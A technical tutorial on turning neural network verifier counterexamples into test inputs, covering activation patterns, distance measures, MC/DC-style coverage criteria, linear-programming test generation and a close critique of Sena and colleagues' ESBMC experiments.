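# Using neural network verifiers to find similar inputs that change a network's coverage or output

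## How a verifier's counterexample becomes a test input

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs, and a property, which is a condition that the network's neurons or outputs must meet for every input in the region. The verifier proves that the property holds, stops without an answer, or returns a counterexample, which is an input from the region that breaks the property.

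People usually run a verifier to get a proof, but a tester can also use its counterexamples as test inputs. A counterexample is an ordinary input that anyone can feed to the network. If the verifier searches a small neighbourhood around a known input, the counterexample is a near copy of that input on which the network behaves differently in some chosen respect, such as which neurons switch on or what answer it gives.

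### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers from input to output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input is the record of which neurons are on and which are off.

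Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, use an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

Call the hidden neurons A and B, in that order. For the input x = 0.749, y = 0.498:

- A has pre-activation 2 × 0.749 − 3 × 0.498 = 0.004, so it is on and contributes 0.004.
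- B has pre-activation 0.749 + 4 × 0.498 = 2.741, so it is on and contributes 2.741.
- The output is f = 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745.

Neuron A is only just on, so raising y from 0.498 to 0.5 lowers its pre-activation to −0.002 and switches it off. The activation pattern changes from (on, on) to (off, on), but the output f hardly changes and is now 2.749.

Within one activation pattern, the network is a linear function. It computes f = 3x + y when both neurons are on and f = x + 4y when only B is on. Two ReLU neurons allow at most four patterns, and n neurons allow at most 2ⁿ. A verifier can in principle answer a question about a ReLU network by checking each linear case. Many current tools use branch and bound, a refinement of this method that discards whole groups of cases at once.

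### What counts as a similar input

The seed input is the given input around which the verifier searches. The radius is the largest distance from the seed that the search allows. It is defined only once a distance measure is chosen, and three measures are common.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed, however much they changed. People call it the "L0 norm", though it is not strictly a norm. Going from (0.749, 0.498) to (0.729, 0.478) lowers both coordinates by 0.02, so the L-infinity distance is 0.02, the L2 distance is about 0.028 and the L0 distance is 2.

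In two dimensions, an L-infinity radius gives a square around the seed and an L2 radius gives a disc. An L0 radius of 1 lets either x or y take any legal value while the other stays fixed.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define the region as all points z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ d, where x is the seed, d is the radius and the user picks the norm. They assume that a human would give every point in the region the same label. The user is responsible for this assumption, since no distance formula guarantees it. For example, Sena and colleagues report an L2 distance of 2.449 between an "A" and an "O" in their 5 × 5 images of vowels (the square root of 6, which six flipped black-or-white pixels would give). A region of radius 2.5 around that "A" therefore includes an image that a human would label "O".

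### Free input, assumption, assertion

The query has three parts. The tester leaves the input free, so that its coordinates are unknowns instead of numbers. An assumption then confines the unknowns to the region. Last comes an assertion, which states the property. For the example network, an L-infinity radius of 0.01 and the property f ≥ 2.7, the query looks roughly like this as a C program:

```
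float x = nondet_float(), y = nondet_float();
assume(fabs(x - 0.749) <= 0.01 && fabs(y - 0.498) <= 0.01);
float f = relu(2*x - 3*y) + relu(x + 4*y);
assert(f >= 2.7);
```

This is the style of ESBMC, the verifier that Sena and colleagues extended. ESBMC is a general program checker, and it handles a neural network like any other program. Its *Documentation* lists C, C++, CUDA and Python among the languages it supports. The "nondet" call marks a variable that may hold any value. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) explains that the "assume" call loops forever if its condition is false and otherwise does nothing. An input outside the region therefore never reaches the assertion and cannot violate it.

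ESBMC unrolls the program's loops and translates the result into one logical formula that is true exactly when the input lies in the region, the network's arithmetic holds, and the property is false. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, those values are the counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds.

This query is simple enough to solve by hand. Near the seed, f rises with both x and y, so its lowest value in the square is at the lower-left corner, (0.739, 0.488). There f = 2.705, so the property holds. If the radius is doubled to 0.02, the corner moves to (0.729, 0.478), where f = 2.665, and the property fails. The solver may then return that corner or any other point in the square with f below 2.7, not necessarily the one nearest the seed.

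### Three possible answers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rules for the field's annual contest. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and none for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

"Holds" means that no input in the region breaks the property, in the network as the verifier models it. The result does not cover inputs even slightly outside the region. A property also holds if no input satisfies its assumption, because then no input can break its assertion. For example, Sena and colleagues print the range of x and y as [0.749, 0.498]. Read as an interval, this range is empty because its lower bound exceeds its upper bound, so a verifier given it would report that any property holds. Their arithmetic shows that they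 mean the single point x = 0.749, y = 0.498.

"Violated" means that at least one input violates the property, and the verifier supplies that input. The user can check this without trusting the verifier by running the network on the input, which is called a replay. When two tools disagreed, the competition's organisers accepted a claimed violation only if its counterexample was valid. They discarded the outputs that the tools had reported and recomputed them from the inputs.

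An "unknown" result leaves open whether a counterexample exists. A complete verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2025 contest, claim that it is complete for ReLU networks. Real runs have a time limit, so even complete verifiers can return "unknown".

### Asserting the opposite of what one wants

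A verifier searches for inputs that break an assertion, so to get an input with some feature, the tester must assert that no input has it. A short program in ESBMC's *non determinism* guide does this for a problem outside neural networks. It leaves three whole numbers x, y and z unspecified, assumes that they lie between 0 and 16,384, and asserts that x² + y² never equals z². ESBMC returns a Pythagorean triple as the counterexample.

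The same method works for neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on. Suppose the seed is (0.749, 0.5), which switches on only B, and a tester wants a nearby input that switches on both hidden neurons. The right assertion is the opposite of that goal, "at most one hidden neuron is on". Every counterexample then has both neurons on, and (0.749, 0.498) is one. An easy mistake is to assert the goal itself, "both hidden neurons are on". The seed already violates that assertion, so the verifier can return the seed unchanged.

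"Some input has high coverage" is equivalent to "it is false that all inputs have low coverage", so the input a solver finds can be described in two ways. *Verifying a specification*, in the guide to Vehicle (a tool that translates readable specifications into verifier queries), calls it a counterexample to a "for all" statement or a witness to an "exists" statement.

The table gives four queries around the seed (0.749, 0.498), with L-infinity radii and answers worked out by hand.

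| Wanted | Property to assert | Radius | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 2x − 3y > 0 | 0.01 | violated, for instance by (0.749, 0.5) |
| B off | x + 4y > 0 | 0.01 | holds: no such input |
| f below 2.7 | f ≥ 2.7 | 0.01 | holds: no such input |
| f below 2.7 | f ≥ 2.7 | 0.02 | violated, for instance by (0.729, 0.478) |

Sena and colleagues describe their coverage property inconsistently in the 2020 paper. They write that "neuron coverage must reach at least 50%", but also that a counterexample is a similar input that reaches more than 50%. Such an input would satisfy the property, not violate it. For three of the four coverage criteria they tried, the verdict is SAFE, and they explain that no input could raise the coverage. For the fourth, the verdict is UNSAFE, and ESBMC supplied the input x = 4, y = 1.3125. These verdicts are consistent only with an assertion that set an upper limit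 on coverage, so that an input exceeding the limit would be a counterexample.

The wording may be left over from another experiment in the same paper, where the property requires a fixed set of images to cover at least 80% of the neurons. The direction of the inequality hardly matters with fixed images, because there is only one coverage figure to compare with the threshold. When the verifier can choose the input, however, the wrong direction produces an input with low coverage, which is not the goal.

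In ESBMC, "assert" states the property that a counterexample violates, but in VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, it describes the counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines assertions as constraints on the network's variables. Under the competition rules, a property counts as proven if the solver shows that nothing satisfies the specification. A tester looking for an input that makes f less than 2.7 therefore asserts f ≥ 2.7 in ESBMC and f < 2.7 in VNN-LIB.

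### Mutation without random edits

Sena and colleagues say that the verifier "mutates the input vector" until it finds a similar image with the required coverage. In fuzzing, a testing method, mutation means making random edits to a seed input, running the software on each result and keeping the inputs that trigger new behavior. The verifier's solver instead treats the input as a set of unknowns and works out their values from the constraints.

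The example network shows when this matters. To switch A off within a radius of 0.01, random edits are fine, because about 43% of the square does the job. Now ask for f below 2.7 with a radius of 0.0115. Such inputs exist, but they fill a tiny triangle in one corner of the square, and a uniformly random edit lands there about once in 3,200 tries. At a radius of 0.01 there are none, and a fuzzer could run for a week without being able to say so. A complete verifier can tell the two cases apart. (In two dimensions a patient fuzzer would still do well enough. An image has hundreds of dimensions or more, and a corner of that region is a much smaller target.)

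A third way to search is a gradient attack, which follows the slope of the network's output to look for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, names the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as well-known gradient attacks. The same idea works on the toy network, even though that network has no classes. The slope at the seed shows that f falls if x and y both fall, and one step of 0.0115 down in each coordinate lands in the corner. At a radius of 0.01 the same method finds nothing, but that doesn't prove there is nothing to find. The slope points the right way along the whole step here, but it may not in a large network.

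### From checking images to changing them

Before the work of Sena and colleagues, Huang and colleagues had reduced verification to an exhaustive search for adversarial examples in a region divided into finitely many steps. They suggested showing any they found to human testers or using them to fine-tune the network. Sun and colleagues had also proposed the four coverage criteria that both Sena papers use, along with a method that generates test cases by perturbing inputs.

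In 2019 Sena and colleagues used ESBMC's GPU version both to find adversarial examples and to check coverage. In the search for adversarial examples, they let the verifier vary the image within an L2 radius of a known one. For coverage, they used fixed images and checked whether the 200 images of the training set covered 80% of the neurons, which they did not under any of the four criteria. They left generating test cases from coverage criteria to future work. The 2020 paper did this by letting the verifier change the input for coverage as well, though it tried this only on the two-neuron network above.

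That leaves two kinds of query, distinguished by the part of the network the assertion constrains. A coverage query constrains the hidden neurons and yields a similar input that changes which of them are active. The tester needs a coverage criterion, which is a list of internal conditions to bring about, but doesn't need to know the right answer for the new input. The new input need not be a failure. For example, (0.749, 0.5) turns A off but changes f by only 0.004.

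An output query constrains the network's answer and yields an input similar to the seed that gets a different answer. Calling that answer wrong requires an oracle, which is a way of determining the right answer. The usual shortcut is to assume that the seed's label is also right for the new input. Afzal and colleagues define a counterexample as a point within the radius whose predicted class differs from the seed's, but they note that a domain expert may not consider such a point an error.

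Standard tools have so far been built for queries about a network's output. VNN-LIB 1.0 could constrain only the input and output. Roy and colleagues add a declaration for hidden layers in version 2.0, so a tester can state a condition on a hidden neuron directly in the query.

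## Asking for a similar input that switches different neurons

Before a tester can ask a verifier for an input that switches different neurons, someone has to choose which switches to test. A network with 200 ReLU neurons allows up to 2²⁰⁰ activation patterns, which is too many to test, so a coverage criterion replaces them with a list short enough to work through. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the intuition that tests with high coverage have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected. This link between coverage and undetected bugs is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

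### Neuron coverage is easy to get

The simplest criterion is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a system called DeepXplore and compares it to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. A tester can also count a neuron only if its output exceeds a threshold above zero, such as 0.5.

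On the example network, the input (0.749, 0.498) switches on A and B and gives a positive output. This single test reaches 100% coverage, so there is nothing left to search for.

Larger networks are not much harder to cover. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons. For each network they picked 25 test images at random and gave the zero-valued pixels values of up to 0.1, so that the input neurons would count as active too. The images reached almost 100% neuron coverage on all ten networks and included no adversarial examples.

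A higher threshold makes the criterion harder to meet, but the coverage figure then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Usman and colleagues ran the standard test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, through an image classifier called ResNet20. Neuron coverage for the same test images was 100% at a threshold of 0.2, 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

Neuron coverage also measures each neuron separately. It records whether a neuron activated, but not whether this affected the next layer.

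### Borrowing a standard from avionics

Engineers who test safety-critical software use a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics standard DO-178C requires. A decision is a true-or-false choice in a program, and its conditions are the simpler true-or-false parts that make it up. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

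Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, explain this with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and their decisions differ, so changing that condition alone can change the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4. Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make every condition and the decision true once and false once, but all the conditions change between them, so they don't show which one changed the decision.

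To apply this to a network, Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A Boolean can only flip, but a neuron's value can change by any amount. They therefore need more than one definition of "change", which leads to the four criteria.

### The four criteria

Let uₙ(x) be the pre-activation of neuron n on input x. Sena and colleagues use three kinds of change between two inputs x₁ and x₂, with definitions adapted from Sun and colleagues.

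- sc(n), a sign change: uₙ is negative for one input and zero or positive for the other. In a ReLU network this means that the neuron switches on or off, give or take the borderline case of exactly zero.
- vc(n), a value change: n keeps its sign, but its two pre-activations pass a test g that the tester chooses, such as uₙ(x₁)/uₙ(x₂) ≥ d.
- dc(L), a distance change: every neuron in layer L keeps its sign, but the layer's values as a whole pass a test h on the distance between them.

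Now let i be a neuron in layer L and j a neuron in the next layer. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the criteria are:

```
sign-sign       SS(i, j) = sc(i) ∧ sc(j) ∧ ¬sc(m) for every other m in L
sign-value      SV(i, j) = sc(i) ∧ vc(j) ∧ ¬sc(m) for every other m in L
distance-sign   DS(L, j) = dc(L) ∧ sc(j)
distance-value  DV(L, j) = dc(L) ∧ vc(j)
```

The first half of each name describes the earlier layer and the second half the later neuron. Sign-sign cover, the closest to MC/DC, requires exactly one neuron in the earlier layer to flip and j to flip with it. In sign-value cover, one neuron flips and j changes in size but keeps its sign. Distance-sign cover requires j to flip when no neuron in the earlier layer does. In distance-value cover, no neuron flips and only the values change.

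Sena and colleagues illustrate all four with a network that has two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output. Going from (1, −3) to (1, −1) flips one neuron in the first hidden layer, from −0.50 to 0.10, and both neurons in the second layer flip too. That is sign-sign cover of two pairs. Going from (1, −1) to (1, −1.2) flips nothing in the first layer, but one second-layer neuron drops from 0.090 to −0.056, which is distance-sign cover. The same step also gives sign-value cover one layer further on, because that neuron is the only one in its layer to flip and the output halves from 0.353 to 0.176. Between (1, −3) and (1, −7) no neuron changes sign anywhere, though the values move a lot, so only distance-value cover is possible. (All the numbers in their table change in strict proportion to the second input, so they must have left out the sigmoid activation that the network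 is supposed to have. The signs illustrate the definitions anyway.)

The three extra criteria exist because a neuron's value can change a lot without its sign flipping, whereas a Boolean condition that doesn't flip, as in the avionics example, stays exactly the same. Even if no signs flip in one layer, enough of these changes in that layer can flip signs in the next.

### Thresholds that decide the outcome

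The tester chooses the tests g and h, and the choice matters a lot. Sun and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the distance in h, so that a small change in one layer must produce a notable change in the next. In 2019 Sena and colleagues instead wrote the condition as "at least d", which favors large changes, but in their 2020 text they again described an upper bound.

For value changes, Sun and colleagues generated tests with a ratio of at least 2 for sign-value cover and at least 5 for distance-value cover, and they admit that these choices are experimental. Sena and colleagues set the minimum ratio, d, to 1, which is so weak that even two identical values pass. The result also depends on which output is divided by which. On the example network, moving from (0.749, 0.498) to (0.749, 0.5) switches A off and raises the output from 2.745 to 2.749. The new output divided by the old is 1.0015,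 which counts as a value change, but the old divided by the new is 0.9985, which doesn't.

The published paper by Sun and colleagues keeps the four-way scheme but replaces "distance" with "value", so distance-sign cover becomes value-sign cover. Usman and colleagues use the newer names and measured how much of each criterion an ordinary test set achieves, counting groups of neurons instead of single ones to keep the work manageable. On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 96% neuron coverage but only 11% sign-sign cover, 8% sign-value, 14% value-sign and 15% value-value. Sign-sign cover stayed below 45% on all five networks in that comparison. The looser criteria varied much more, with value-value cover reaching 100% on LeNet-1, a smaller relative of LeNet-5.

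### Writing "at least a share P" as an assertion

A verifier needs a condition that is true or false, so Sena and colleagues compare the coverage with a required share P. For sign-sign cover, their property is

(sum of SS over the network) / NT ≥ P

where NT is the total number of neurons. The other three properties have the same form. Read literally, the numerator adds up covered pairs, but in their worked example they count the distinct neurons that belong to covered pairs. Sun and colleagues divide the number of covered pairs by the number of all pairs. The two conventions can give very different percentages for the same tests.

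With a fixed set of images, the assertion is the property as written. To get a new input, the tester asserts the opposite of the goal, as with any other feature. Take (2, 2) as the seed on the example network. There A has pre-activation −2, B has 10, and the output is 10. A query for an input that raises sign-value cover to at least 50% could look like this:

```
float x = nondet_float(), y = nondet_float();
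assume(fabs(x - 2) <= 2 && fabs(y - 2) <= 2);
float a = 2*x - 3*y, b = x + 4*y;
float f = relu(a) + relu(b);
bool flipA = (a >= 0);         /* A is negative at the seed */
bool flipB = (b < 0);          /* B is positive at the seed */
bool changed = (f / 10 >= 1);  /* value change with d = 1 */
int covered = (flipA != flipB && changed) ? 2 : 0;
assert(covered / 3.0 < 0.5);
```

The expression `flipA != flipB` is true when exactly one hidden neuron flips. That neuron and the output then both count as covered, which makes 2 of 3. The seed's values are constants in the program, so the solver only has to find x and y.

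### The letter "U" and a noisy copy

Sena and colleagues print the pre-activations of their vowel-recognition network for two 5 × 5 images, a clean "U" and a "U" with some noise. Their table has 14 neurons in three layers of 5, 4 and 5. Only three of them change sign:

| Neuron | Clean "U" | Noisy "U" |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, neuron 1 | −1.885 | 4.620 |
| Second hidden layer, neuron 4 | 0.574 | −2.029 |
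| Output 5 | −0.556 | 3.356 |

One neuron changes sign in each layer, so the two images give sign-sign cover for two pairs of neurons. The first pair is the two hidden neurons that change sign, and the second is the later of those neurons and output 5. Because the pairs share a neuron, they cover three distinct neurons out of 14, or 21%. The property requires 80%, so it fails for these two images. Sun and colleagues' rule counts pairs instead, which would give 2 of 40, or 5%.

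This network uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and never switches a neuron off. A sign change here means that the neuron's output crosses 0.5. Calling this a switch is still fair. Calculated from the printed values, the output of the first neuron in the table rises from 0.13 to 0.99, while no other neuron in its layer changes by more than 0.05. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the effect on the next layer to that neuron, as MC/DC intends.

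The network gives both images the same label, even though the noisy "U" is a useful new test by the sign-sign criterion. Output 5 is by far the largest of the five outputs for each image. After the sigmoid, it rises from 0.36 to 0.97, so the noise increased the network's confidence in that label.

The same numbers also give coverage for the other three criteria. Both hidden layers contain a flip, so neither distance criterion covers anything. Sign-value cover depends on which image comes first. With the clean "U" as x₁ and d = 1, it covers 4 of 14 neurons, or 29%, partly because a pre-activation's drop from 5.33 to 5.26 counts as a value change. With the noisy "U" as x₁, it covers 7 of 14, or 50%. Sign-value cover needs a better threshold, because swapping the two images nearly doubles its coverage.

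Sena and colleagues give the network's size as 25 × 10 × 4 × 5, which would mean 10 neurons in the first hidden layer, but their table lists only 5. With 10, the share would be 3 of 19, or 16%. If any of the five missing neurons changed sign, the first pair would no longer count.

### Two hundred training images against an 80% requirement

In 2020 Sena and colleagues repeated their check of the 200 training images, which again fell short of 80% coverage under every criterion. The runs had averaged about 20 minutes in 2019. In the 2020 study, the team compared ESBMC with and without interval analysis, which first computes lower and upper bounds for every variable in the program and then gives them to the solver as extra assumptions.

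| Criterion | With interval analysis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 820 s | 1,282 s |
| Distance-sign | 869 s | 1,221 s |
| Sign-value | 935 s | 1,709 s |
| Distance-value | 979 s | 1,804 s |

Interval analysis makes the check 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. This is a decent improvement, but smaller than the order-of-magnitude speed-up for checking coverage claimed in the paper's introduction.

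These runs involve no search, because all the inputs are deterministic, as Sena and colleagues say. An ordinary program could run the 200 images through the network, count the covered neurons, and report the share. The assertion yields only a yes or a no, so it can't distinguish 79% coverage from 5%. Sena and colleagues then added noise to the dataset and repeated the check, but they give no coverage figures for the noisy set.

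It isn't clear that any set of images could have met the 80% requirement for distance-sign and distance-value cover. The formulas for both criteria refer to one neuron j and the whole layer before it, so presumably only j counts as covered. A neuron in the first hidden layer can't be j because no hidden layer comes before it, which leaves at most 9 of the 14 listed neurons, or 64%. If this reading is right, we can't conclude anything about the training set from its failure to meet the requirement.

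### Letting the solver change the input

The verifier actually searches only in the mutation experiment on the example network, where the required share was 50%. Sign-value cover was the only criterion that yielded an input, (4, 1.3125). The last column of the table, calculated by hand, gives the most that any two inputs can cover.

| Criterion | Verdict | Time with interval analysis | Time without | Most that two inputs can cover |
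|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | SAFE | 0.67 s | 0.71 s | 0 of 3 neurons |
| Distance-sign | SAFE | 26.0 s | 29.4 s | 0 of 3 |
| Sign-value | UNSAFE | 0.61 s | 0.64 s | 2 of 3 |
| Distance-value | SAFE | 27.5 s | 28.7 s | 1 of 3 |

The paper states neither the seed nor the range in which ESBMC searched, so any explanation of (4, 1.3125) has to be a reconstruction. The best clue is a remark that the inputs x = 2 and y = 2 also violate the condition. Paired with each other, the two inputs fit:

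| | (2, 2) | (4, 1.3125) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation of A | −2 | 4.0625 |
| Pre-activation of B | 10 | 9.25 |
| Output f | 10 | 13.3125 |

Neuron A changes sign, B keeps its sign, and the output grows by a third. With (4, 1.3125) as x₁, the output ratio is 1.33, which passes the test with d = 1. This gives sign-value cover of A and the output, which are 2 of the 3 neurons, or 67%, above the 50% limit.

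The two inputs cannot both be counterexamples to the same third, unnamed seed. Sign-value cover on this network requires two inputs whose activation patterns differ in exactly one hidden neuron. The point (2, 2) has the pattern (off, on), so its seed's pattern would have to be (on, on) or (off, off). The point (4, 1.3125) has the pattern (on, on), so its seed's pattern would have to be (off, on) or (on, off). No single seed can meet both conditions. Sena and colleagues may have used different seeds for the two inputs, but the simpler reading is that (2, 2) was the seed, or at least the other input in the pair.

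The three SAFE verdicts follow from the network's structure. Its output is a sum of two ReLU values, so the output's pre-activation is never negative and can't change sign. Sign-sign and distance-sign cover both need a sign change in the later layer, where the output is the only neuron. Distance-value cover is possible, but if it counts only the output, it reaches at most 1 of 3 neurons, or 33%. The SAFE verdict is some evidence that it does count only the output. If it also counted the two hidden neurons, almost any pair of inputs with the same activation pattern would reach 100%, and ESBMC should have reported a violation unless the range was very restrictive.

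So neither a wider search range nor a better solver would have helped with these three criteria. The distance criteria took about 40 times as long as the other two. One likely reason is that they are defined using Euclidean distance, and a solver that models every bit of the arithmetic takes a long time to handle squares and square roots.

The returned input may also be farther from the seed than necessary. If (2, 2) was the seed, ESBMC returned an input at an L-infinity distance of 2, when (2.75, 1.8) would have satisfied the query at a distance of 0.75. A tester who wants a closer input has to set a small radius or repeat the query with smaller and smaller radii.

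What the experiment does establish is that the method works from end to end: a tester can write a coverage criterion as an assertion, and a general program checker can return an input that satisfies the criterion. But with three neurons, pencil and paper give the same four verdicts, so the experiment is no evidence about networks of a useful size. Sena and colleagues report that they couldn't check larger networks because the formulas exceeded the solvers' limits. (Sun and colleagues avoid that problem by fixing most of the activation pattern in advance and leaving the rest to linear programming.)

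Sena and colleagues go further and conclude that inputs similar to (4, 1.3125) can probably produce "a violation and an adversarial case". The experiment gives no support for the adversarial case, because the example network outputs a single number and has no class label that a similar input could change.

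## Generating covering inputs one activation pattern at a time

ESBMC puts every activation pattern of a network into a single formula, and Sena and colleagues found that these formulas soon become too large for the solver. Sun and colleagues pick one activation pattern before calling a solver, which leaves a linear program. Standard software solves it in under a second for networks with a few hundred neurons. However, a failed search proves much less than it would with ESBMC, because it covers only the patterns that were tried.

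### Turning one activation pattern into linear constraints

A linear program looks for numbers that make one linear expression as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network doesn't fit this form, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero. If we decide in advance which side of the bend each neuron is on, only straight pieces remain. For a neuron with pre-activation u and output v, the constraints are:

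```
on:   u ≥ 0  and  v = u
off:  u < 0  and  v = 0
```

Each u is also linear in the previous layer's outputs. When every neuron has these constraints, the solutions are exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern.

To switch a particular neuron, the tester needs a pattern that differs from the seed's. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, build one like this:

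1. Run the seed through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Copy the pattern for all layers before the target neuron's layer.
3. Reverse the condition on the target neuron.
4. Leave out the later layers, which have no effect on the target.
5. Ask the solver for the input closest to the seed that meets these constraints.

For neuron coverage, the other neurons in the target's layer can switch on or off freely. Sign-sign cover requires a neuron to flip in each of two adjacent layers, so the program also fixes the activation states of the remaining neurons in the earlier layer.

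The distance in the last step must also be linear. L-infinity distance works because "no coordinate changes by more than t" is two linear inequalities per coordinate. L2 distance doesn't work because it contains squares.

### The nearest flip from (2, 2)

At the seed (2, 2), the example network has A off, with pre-activation −2, and B on, with pre-activation 10. The program for switching A on and keeping B on is:

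```
minimise    t
subject to  −t ≤ x − 2 ≤ t
            −t ≤ y − 2 ≤ t
            2x − 3y ≥ 0      (A switches on)
            x + 4y ≥ 0       (B stays on)
```

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. Raising x by t and lowering y by t increases A's pre-activation by 5t, and no other change of that size increases it more. The pre-activation must rise by 2, so t = 0.4 and the nearest input is (2.4, 1.6). B stays on with a value of 8.8, and the output falls from 10 to 8.8.

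ESBMC's counterexample, (4, 1.3125), is at a distance of 2 from the seed, five times as far. However, ESBMC's sign-value query also required the output not to fall. When the linear program includes that requirement, as 3x + y ≥ 10, the nearest input is about (2.73, 1.82), at a distance of 0.73.

Minimising the distance puts the answer right on the boundary, where rounding error can keep a neuron off. At (2.4, 1.6), A's pre-activation is exactly 0, which Sun and colleagues count as on. But double-precision arithmetic gives about −9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so A stays off. A tester can avoid this by requiring a small margin, such as 2x − 3y ≥ 0.01, which increases the distance by only 0.002.

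### What a failed program rules out

Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with a neuron C whose pre-activation is a − 1, where a is A's output. A tester wants to switch C on, again starting from (2, 2). A is off at the seed, so the program copies that condition and fixes a at 0. C's pre-activation is then −1 for every x and y, so the program has no solution at any distance from the seed.

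But the input (2.7, 1.3), only 0.7 away, switches C on by first switching A on. A complete verifier used to prove that C stays off within a radius of 1 would find such an input, because it must also check the patterns in which A is on.

Linear programming finds an input pair only if one exists within the chosen activation pattern. Sun and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that it returns a pair "as long as one exists", but the DeepConcolic paper explains more clearly that several patterns may activate the target neuron and the tester has to choose one before building the program. In one of their networks, the layer before the target has 67 neurons and so up to 2⁶⁷ patterns, of which a failed program rules out one.

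A tester can sometimes get around the problem in two steps. The first program switches A on and returns (2.4, 1.6). If that input becomes the new seed, the copied pattern has A on, and the program for C now has a solution. This works only if the tester picks a useful intermediate step, and failures along the way still prove nothing about untried patterns.

### Results on ten digit networks

Sun and colleagues first used linear programming for their four MC/DC-style criteria, in a tool that the DeepConcolic paper calls DeepCover. They ran it on the ten MNIST networks from their neuron-coverage experiment, all at least 97% accurate. The table gives the lowest and highest results across these networks. The last column is the share of generated test pairs that were adversarial examples.

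| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Distance-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Distance-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

These are high figures for criteria that ordinary test images mostly fail to meet. But the two distance criteria were easier to meet than their definitions suggest, because Sun and colleagues left out the condition on how much the earlier layer must change, partly to save time. Sign-sign cover, the strictest test of the method, fell below 90% on three networks, all with five hidden layers. Sun and colleagues observed that pairs deeper in a network can be harder to cover. This may be partly because a deeper target requires copying a longer pattern.

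The programs are small. One of the networks has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. For a pair in its first two hidden layers, the program has 864 variables, with 784 for the pixels, 78 for the first-layer neurons and 2 others. Each further layer adds one variable and two constraints per neuron, so the program grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not the number of patterns. On a laptop, the CPLEX solver took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds per program across three of the networks.

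The number of programs is the bigger problem. This network has 13,263 neuron pairs even without the input layer, so trying each once at the measured speeds would take almost three hours. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten largest incoming weights of each later neuron, and they report similar coverage and similar shares of adversarial examples. Doing the same here would leave 1,920 pairs.

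Linear programming doesn't work for sigmoid networks such as the vowel recogniser of Sena and colleagues. For those, and for very large networks, Sun and colleagues wrote a gradient search. It starts with a labelled image and a second point generated by the fast gradient sign method. If too many other neurons have changed between the two, the search moves the second point back along the gradient. Otherwise, it moves that point further out. It stops when the pair meets the criterion or it reaches the step limit.

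On a CIFAR-10 network, this search reached more than 90% sign-sign cover, and on average 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial examples. The coverage criterion can't take all the credit for that share, because the search starts with the fast gradient sign method, which is itself a gradient attack. But the starting point can't fully explain the share either, because on VGG16, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, only 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests from the same search were adversarial. The VGG16 tests targeted pairs of neuron groups instead of single neurons.

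### How DeepConcolic chooses its next program

DeepConcolic, the tool from the 2018 concolic testing paper, automates the choice of seed and target. Concolic testing of ordinary software alternates between concrete runs on actual inputs and symbolic analysis of the path a run took through the program. In a ReLU network, the activation pattern takes the place of the path.

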